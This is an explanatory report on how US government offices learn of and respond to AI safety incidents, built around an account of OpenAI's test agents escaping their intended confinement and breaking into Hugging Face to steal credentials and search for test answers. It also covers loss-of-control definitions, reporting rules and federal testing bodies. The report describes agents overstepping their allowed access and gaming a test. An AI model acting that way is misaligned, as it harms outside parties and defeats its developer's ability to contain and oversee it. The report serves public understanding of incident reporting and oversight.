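# How governments learn of AI safety incidents, and what they do with the reports

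## What is an AI safety incident, and which government offices might hear of one?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or compromise causes harm or an unauthorized action. A criminal may use a chatbot to write malicious code, an attacker may take over a company's AI model, or a model may enter computers without permission while working on a task its developer set. In 2026, American AI companies disclosed cyberattacks involving their own models, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

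The developer, the company that built the system, is usually the first to be able to explain such an event, because it holds the records of what the system did. A government normally has no such records, so it depends on the developer, the victim, an outside researcher or a newspaper, unless its own investigators find the evidence. How soon it learns of the event depends a good deal on who has to tell which office about what, and therefore on how each law or agency defines the event.

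Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several laws define a frontier model by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. These definitions can become outdated because the most capable models change every few months, but a compute threshold written into law stays the same until legislators amend it.

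### Harm, near miss and bad test result

Suppose a company builds an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) to prepare medicine orders for hospitals. Before release, engineers test the agent on made-up patients, and it orders ten times the right dose. This is a bad test result, but there was no patient to hurt. The company fixes what it can and sells the agent. At a real hospital, the agent repeats the mistake, but a pharmacist notices the error and cancels the order. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. On another ward, nobody checks the order, and a patient takes the dose and falls ill. Any definition of an AI incident should cover this harm.

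Specialists disagree about the pharmacist's case. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "incident" to events that lead to actual harm. This includes harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, is broader and accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the OECD's reporting framework as sharing this broader approach, although the framework itself repeats the distinction between incidents and hazards. Company lawyers deciding whether to report a near miss may well disagree about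 what the framework means too.

AIAAIC, another register of AI incidents, has a different limitation in its definition, which covers only an event "that becomes public". That suits a register compiled from published accounts, but it would be useless as the basis of a reporting duty, which is meant to tell an authority about incidents that are not public. The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor has a similar limitation for now because it finds its cases in the media, so an official who relied on it would learn of an incident only after the media had reported it.

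Unauthorized action is harder to classify. An agent might enter a stranger's computers, look around and leave without taking or breaking anything. Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to organizations as harm to property, so if the victim pays for an investigation, that expense might make the intrusion an incident under their definition. If the victim never notices, the intrusion is arguably only a hazard. A definition that includes unauthorized action would count it as an incident whether or not anyone could show a loss.

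An incident can also happen before a product has any customers. Perset and Aranda say explicitly that developing a system may cause harm before anyone deploys it widely. If the medicine agent altered a real hospital's records during its trial in the mock hospital, that would be an incident even though the company's engineers were only running a test.

### Loss of control

As a working definition, loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its developer's intent and the developer cannot readily stop or correct it. Official texts differ widely in what they require. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines it in terms of people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The 2025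 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was much stricter, requiring systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies both definitions to an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test. Under the EU wording, the user has arguably lost control because they failed to direct the system reliably. The Safety Report's wording excludes the case because the user can easily regain control. The *Playbook* also notes that this wording leaves unclear how to classify a system that people could bring back under control only with extreme difficulty and expense.

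The 2026 edition of the Safety Report closes the gap by including scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for emergency planning because it leaves out everything short of catastrophe. The definition looks too narrow for deciding when to notify a government. An agent that moved through another firm's network for a weekend before its developer shut it down would probably not meet it, but the network's owner would want to know, and the authorities quite possibly would too.

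### Test results, vulnerability notices and reports of events

AI companies send governments other safety information as well, and it is easy to mistake it for incident reporting.

A pre-release test result describes what a model can do under conditions that evaluators chose, with no victim and no date of occurrence. In the United States, much of this testing falls to a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, when the unit was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards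 reduced or removed, so that evaluators can examine its capabilities and risks thoroughly. The announcement covers testing before and after release, research and information sharing, but mentions no obligation to report incidents.

A software vulnerability notice describes a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. Whoever finds the flaw reports its location to the program's maker or to an agency that coordinates repairs. The notice is useful even if nobody has exploited the flaw, and the repair is much the same whether a person or an AI model found it.

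A report of an event records what happened, when, to whom, through which system and with what damage. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, sets out what such a report could contain. It cuts 88 possible items from four existing schemes to 29, seven of them mandatory. Governments lacked this kind of information, or received it late, when AI systems broke into other people's computers.

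A single episode can produce all of these. Suppose the medicine agent, while being tested in the mock hospital, discovers a previously unknown flaw in the ordering software and uses it to enter a real hospital's network. The developer may tell CAISI how skilled the agent is and tell the software's maker about the flaw. If the developer stops there, nobody has told the hospital or any authority about the intrusion.

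### The Office of Science and Technology Policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has less authority over AI companies than its name suggests. Congress created it in 1976 through the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, as Stine (2009) explains in *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a briefing for members of Congress. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent.

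The U.S. Code's *§ 6612. Director; Associate Directors* and the sections that follow it make it the director's "primary function" to give advice, within the president's executive office, on the scientific and technical aspects of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. The director also judges the quality of the federal research effort, helps with research budgets and helps the president coordinate research programmes across agencies. None of these functions includes writing rules for companies, inspecting or fining them, or ordering them to hand over documents.

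OSTP's statute requires the office's director to gather "timely and authoritative information" about significant developments in science and technology, which could reasonably include an AI agent's break-in at another company. But the provision does not require companies to provide this information, so a developer can decline to tell OSTP what happened without breaching the statute. A developer that sells to the government or hopes to influence policy may still judge it unwise to refuse.

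Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director in 2026, is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a position on the president's staff that doesn't require a Senate vote. Presidents can assign him tasks in that role, but neither post gives him regulatory power over AI developers. His influence after an incident comes from his access to the president and to the agencies that do have legal powers. People in Washington have long asked how senior the science adviser should be. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2012) listed the director's title, rank and responsibilities among the matters Congress might want to consider.

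### The other offices

Several other bodies might hear of an incident, and what happens next depends heavily on which one does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the difference between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as one of the main design questions.

| Office | Main role | What it does |
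|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Sean Cairncross, who holds the post in 2026, advises the president on cybersecurity policy from an office in the White House. |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Assists | This part of the Department of Homeland Security helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks. It also takes in reports of cyberattacks. |
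| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates | The FBI investigates computer crime, including break-ins, and brings its evidence to federal prosecutors. |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers intelligence | The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect the government's national security systems. |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests | CAISSI, the former CAISI, evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. |
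| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Regulates | The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law against companies, and can demand documents from them. |
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports | The state's disaster agency takes the reports of critical safety incidents that California's SB 53 requires from frontier developers. |

The FBI, working with prosecutors and courts, and the FTC can use their ordinary legal powers to make a company produce its records. The FBI needs a suspected crime, and the FTC needs a reason within its own field, such as an unfair or deceptive practice. An AI incident may involve neither. AI-assisted computer break-ins are crimes, though, and section 4 of the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting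 them.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The page does not list receiving incident reports among the center's tasks. CAISSI's staff know the models, so it might seem a natural place to send a report, but it works by voluntary agreement and cannot require one.

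### Why federal documents say "super intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), instructs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. CAISSI got its new name as a result. It began as the AI Safety Institute and had already dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, as FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

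The legal scope has not changed so far, because the order uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies in the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition. That could matter more than the change of name because, the commentary notes, agencies have based reporting obligations on the old definition, and states that keep it could end up with rules that no longer match the federal ones.

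## How did the White House learn that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face?

OpenAI told the Trump administration about the break-in shortly before announcing it on 21 July 2026, according to one person who spoke to the press anonymously. Two days after the announcement, a White House official confirmed to Reuters only that Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. No public account names the person who briefed him or gives the date.

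Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. Agents running on these models got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face's computers to look for answers to the test. They took login credentials, some internal data and private source code.

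### When the break-in began

Accounts of the attack give its start as 9 July or 11 July, depending on whether they include its first stage. During that stage, the agents were in other people's systems, which they used as a base. Hugging Face pieced together about 17,600 actions by the agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, counted only the intrusion into his own company when he gave Reuters the dates 11 to 13 July. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

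OpenAI's records fit this explanation. According to a table of events in OpenAI's August technical report, the agents first extracted internal information from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They ran their first command there that afternoon. The end date is not in dispute. The last action on 13 July came after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, so 13 July is also the date of containment.

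The timeline could arguably start in May. On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run searched Hugging Face using a user's access token that was already public, and on 26 May other agents used several such tokens to create files and programs on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes this as hijacking accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities. OpenAI says the 26 May activity happened in unrelated research and that it has no evidence connecting that activity with the July break-in. The account owners might reasonably regard the May episode as a separate incident with its own delay.

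### Hugging Face reports an unknown attacker

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. It ended the attack two days later, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. That would put detection at about 11 July.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The notice described an attack that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model had powered the agent, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and a freely downloadable one. It said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them or say when it had done so.

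Reuters' sources said Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, and that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's hacking until well after that call. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

The order of events doesn't depend on Reuters' anonymous sources, though. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI dates its own discovery to 20 July. Only the claim that the agency was the FBI rests on those sources. The bureau declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the timing of any report to the FBI as an open question.

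If the FBI received the report by 16 July, part of the federal government knew about the break-in at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But the report would have been a complaint about an unidentified attacker, so the FBI would not have learned from Hugging Face that a leading American developer had failed to contain its own test, which is the part that most concerns AI policy. The public accounts do not show whether the FBI passed anything to OSTP or the National Cyber Director. White House staff could also have read the public notice on Hugging Face's website.

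### OpenAI discovers its own part

OpenAI had some warning before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

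JFrog therefore heard from OpenAI two weeks before Hugging Face did. But no one would have learned from the vulnerability notice that OpenAI's agents might attack an outside company. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this inquiry to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on what OpenAI had disclosed by 7 August. Reuters' sources put the first communication about the hack on or around 20 July, perhaps because they did not count this inquiry.

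On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led the company to link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the staff investigating it did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

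Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. It also said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and told Hugging Face the same day. Making the connection required evidence from both companies, because Hugging Face had the traces of the attack and OpenAI had the logs and files that could explain them.

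OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Who briefed Kratsios?

The best evidence that OpenAI told the government directly is a sentence in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). It cites an unnamed person familiar with the situation, who said OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before making its announcement. The article doesn't identify the officials, the day or the means of contact. "The Trump administration" could equally mean OSTP, the National Cyber Director's office, the Commerce Department or somebody else on the president's staff.

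OpenAI could not have told officials that its agents were responsible until it knew this itself. If both the unnamed source and OpenAI's technical report are accurate, the briefing took place on 20 or 21 July.

The White House official's statement about Kratsios came on 23 July, and Reuters' reports of it vary slightly. In the version CNA carried, the briefing was about OpenAI's model "going rogue". In The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident*, Kratsios received a briefing "on the disclosure", which suggests that the briefing came after OpenAI's announcement or at least dealt with its contents. The difference may just be an editor's choice of words. Either version would fit a call from OpenAI, a memo from another agency, or a summary by Kratsios's own staff of what they had read online.

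Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported on 23 July that it was not entirely clear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The FBI declined to comment when he asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. The National Cyber Director's office and OpenAI had not replied.

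OpenAI's August report does not settle how the White House learned of the break-in. Its account of the initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog, OpenAI's outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that examined the agents' behaviour. Neither this account nor the report's table of key events mentions a notice to any government office. OpenAI may still have notified one, since a list of technical events would not necessarily include a call to Washington. The report also describes a new procedure for such incidents, under which OpenAI intends to assign certain decisions to particular people. The list of decisions includes "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" but has no corresponding item for telling the authorities.

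The public record does not show who briefed Kratsios, the president's science adviser, or when or how they did so. If OpenAI briefed him, it probably did so voluntarily. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that state incident-reporting laws arguably did not cover the break-in. If his staff relied on the announcement, Kratsios found out the same way the public did. Congress may also have had no earlier notice. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that he spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement.

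### How long the news took

The length of the reporting delay depends on which event it is measured from. The table gives the delay in calendar days from the agents' first action in Hugging Face's timeline, their entry into Hugging Face's own systems, containment, and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible.

| Who learned what | Date in July | From first action (9 July) | From entry (11 July) | From containment (13 July) | From OpenAI's discovery (20 July) |
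|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement: a break-in by an unknown attacker | By 16 | At most 7 | At most 5 | At most 3 | At least 4 days before |
| The public: a break-in by an unknown AI agent | 16 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 days before |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's probable role | 20 | 11 | 9 | 7 | Same day |
| Trump administration: OpenAI's role, if the unnamed source is right | 20 or 21 | 11 or 12 | 9 or 10 | 7 or 8 | 0 or 1 |
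| The public: OpenAI's role | 21 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Kratsios: OpenAI's role, as the White House confirmed | By 23 | At most 14 | At most 12 | At most 10 | At most 3 |

The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run roughly from 11 July to the week of OpenAI's announcement. The gap is nine days by OpenAI's own dates, because the company told Hugging Face on 20 July.

Almost all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Once it did, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. By then, Hugging Face had waited a week after containing the attack to learn who was behind it. OpenAI's speed would still raise few objections under a reporting duty that ran from discovery, because the deadline would not start until the developer noticed the incident.

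OpenAI says the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the company could have known by 10 July that something was wrong, ten days before it made the connection, and might have prevented the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event, and it calls for some caution because staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue.

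### What "monitoring" amounted to

On 6 August, two weeks after the official's statement, Reuters called the administration's response "limited" in a story that ARY News published as *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). The response it described consisted of a White House statement about monitoring events and a remark by Trump that he was considering AI controls. The story mentions no order to OpenAI, no demand for its records and no White House inquiry. Officials may have taken other steps in private that they did not describe.

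Trump made his remark on 29 July, when a reporter in the Oval Office asked him about the agent. "We're looking at controls. We're also making sure that we lead," he replied, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump says he's looking at AI controls after OpenAI rogue agent* (2026). He added that he did not want to restrict developers, according to 凤凰网科技's *特朗普回应OpenAI模型失控* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays Reuters. He evidently wanted controls that would not slow the companies down, but these reports do not describe them.

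OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On the day of Trump's remark, he met two Republican senators, Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted. He told reporters they had talked a little about the hack but that it was not the focus of the meetings. Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and two representatives had already proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal officials order a shutdown.

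In June the administration said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for voluntary government tests before release. It had not published the details by 6 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the testing framework called for companies to submit models 30 days before release, and that the administration had decided to keep the framework private.

This plan probably would not have helped in July. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review tied to a release date might never have covered it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework also lacked a process for companies to publicly disclose real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models.

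The White House had been more forceful earlier in the summer. In June it barred Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, citing national security, and it later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. It then lifted both restrictions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer recounted. Those measures responded to what an adversary might do with the models. In the two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, the White House announced no comparable measure.

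Critics from both parties blamed the president's relationship with the technology industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, told Reuters that there was "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff. He said he opposed the administrative state but still wanted at least a basic regulatory system. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said that Trump had been "AWOL because he thinks the billionaire owners of AI companies are on his side". He also accused Trump and Republicans of focusing on blocking state AI laws instead of fixing the problems.

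Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents soon after OpenAI's announcement. By August he was complaining about a "voluntary" review that nobody had seen. Amy Kremer, a conservative organizer who supports Trump, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three companies gave the critics a new case to cite.

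OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to election records cited by Reuters. The donations do not show why the White House responded as it did. Trump's circle also had a policy reason for restraint. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar but remained an outside adviser, has long argued that regulation would slow American companies in their race with Chinese competitors. Trump's remark about making sure "that we lead" is consistent with that view.

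Neither the White House nor Kratsios, the official who was supposed to be monitoring the situation, responded when Reuters asked for comment on the criticism.

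## What can the White House and federal agencies do with a report?

Most federal officials who receive a report of an AI incident can pass it on and ask the developer for more information, but they can't make the developer answer. Suppose OpenAI had called Michael Kratsios on 20 July, as soon as it suspected its own agents of the break-in at Hugging Face. Kratsios could have told the president, convened other agencies and asked OpenAI for its logs. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, could have done much the same. CISA could have offered Hugging Face help. If the attack had exposed a flaw in software the government uses, CISA could also have ordered civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but such orders don't bind private companies.

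The FBI and the Commerce Department have stronger powers, but these depend on a suspected crime or on export law. For about fifteen months, from 2023 to 2025, the federal government had a policy of requiring regular reports from the developers of the most powerful models.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

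The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule was to apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>.

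Developers had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

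Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 did not list incidents among the things companies had to report. If a model had broken into a stranger's network in 2024, its developer would not have had to tell the Commerce Department by any deadline. Companies might still have revealed some incidents indirectly. The theft of a model would arguably have changed who possessed its weights, and a hacking test that went beyond its intended limits might have appeared among the red-team results. But those results concerned the model's performance, so a company could probably have reported that its model was good at hacking without naming the victim.

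President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This did not repeal the Defense Production Act, because a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. A president who wanted a federal duty to report incidents could try to base one on the same law, provided Congress keeps it in force.

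### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took more than sixteen months to set up its own review process. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about cybersecurity, but four of its provisions affect what the government might learn from AI developers or do with the information.

| Provision | Who is responsible | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop it; the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | A measure of how well a model can hack |
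| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Government access to covered models for up to 30 days before wider release |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | A place to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair |
| Criminal enforcement | Attorney General | Priority for cases against people who use AI to break into computers |

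The order gives Kratsios an advisory role. It refers to him by his position on the president's staff, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and does not mention OSTP. The agencies must consult him about the benchmark and the framework, and the NSA's director consults him, "as appropriate", before designating a model. He cannot designate a model himself or overrule the NSA.

In the White House text, the 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That may be well before the model's public release, which news reports usually describe as the end of the period. The government may also have much less than 30 days, because the order says "up to".

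Even when the NSA designates a model as covered, the developer doesn't have to hand it over. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the order's text forbids an "FDA for AI", to which some officials had publicly compared the planned system. The FDA approves medicines before they go on sale. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still thought the order significant because it creates a lasting system for review, including the NSA's benchmarks. The Congressional Research Service was more doubtful, warning of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

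None of these provisions sets up a channel for incident reports. The clearinghouse comes closest, since it would have been a sensible place to report the flaw in JFrog's server software that OpenAI's agents exploited. But its job is to find and confirm flaws and get patches distributed, and the order gives it no role in recording which companies an AI agent has attacked. Its funding was also uncertain, because the Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 fiscal year.

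Officials would not have learned of the break-in from early access to a model either. One of the two models behind OpenAI's agents was GPT-5.6 Sol. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. In Hugging Face's timeline, the agents' first action was on the same day. Officials could have known a great deal about what GPT-5.6 could do without knowing what agents running on it were doing in other people's computers.

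The provision on criminal enforcement gives prosecutors a reason to act on a report. It covers "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which plainly includes a criminal who uses a chatbot to hack. It is less clear whether it includes a developer whose agents break into a computer by mistake during a test. That uncertainty might make a company consult its lawyers before it reports an incident to the federal government.

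Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI in national security. In it, he also directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology, in consultation with Kratsios. This help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer could presumably use these contacts to tell the NSA about an incident, but the Service's summary of the memorandum mentions no duty to do so.

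### What the August deadline settled

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the official would not describe its contents, say who had seen it or say when companies would start using it.

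The next day, the White House went over the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on an earlier draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details of the framework before the meeting. Forlini's sources called the document under review the "current draft", so it may not have been quite as finished as the official suggested. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

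The White House also had no plans to publish the framework and intended to give the details only to participating companies, three people told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" a document widely just because it was unclassified.

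Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The secrecy was also a commercial problem for companies outside the process. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign governments would count as trusted partners with early access to models.

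CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished by 10 September, so the public cannot check whether it asks developers to report incidents. The executive order doesn't list incident reporting among the things the framework should cover. Axios reported in September that the framework lacked a process for publicly disclosing incidents caused by unreleased models. Axios's report doesn't rule out a clause about telling the government privately, but no public account describes one.

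### CAISSI's tests and its budget

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could follow up an incident report by testing the model again to see whether it repeated the behaviour, which most other offices could not do. That would let the government check a developer's explanation instead of accepting it.

The unit would need the developer's cooperation. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

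Investigating an agent's behaviour requires a record of its steps as well as access to the model. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said an agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but make a huge mistake along the way, which an evaluator will miss without looking at every step. After an incident, CAISSI would have to ask the developer for the record of those steps.

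The unit, then called CAISI, received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. This is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Kratsios told the House science committee on 22 July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organization that could recruit them for "tours of duty" in government.

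The hearing took place the day after OpenAI's announcement. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a bill to put CAISI into law, cited the "loss of control at OpenAI" as evidence that the unit's work was urgent, and thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios therefore heard about the break-in from a congressman in a public hearing, though he may already have been briefed privately. FedScoop's account includes no comment from Kratsios on the incident.

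The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. Some officials thought this had to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

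### The order to stop publishing

In June, administration officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times article. These people also said the White House had told the centre to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

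The same article describes a dispute over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and the executive order was a victory for them. Some other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. NSPM-11's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was "working closely together".

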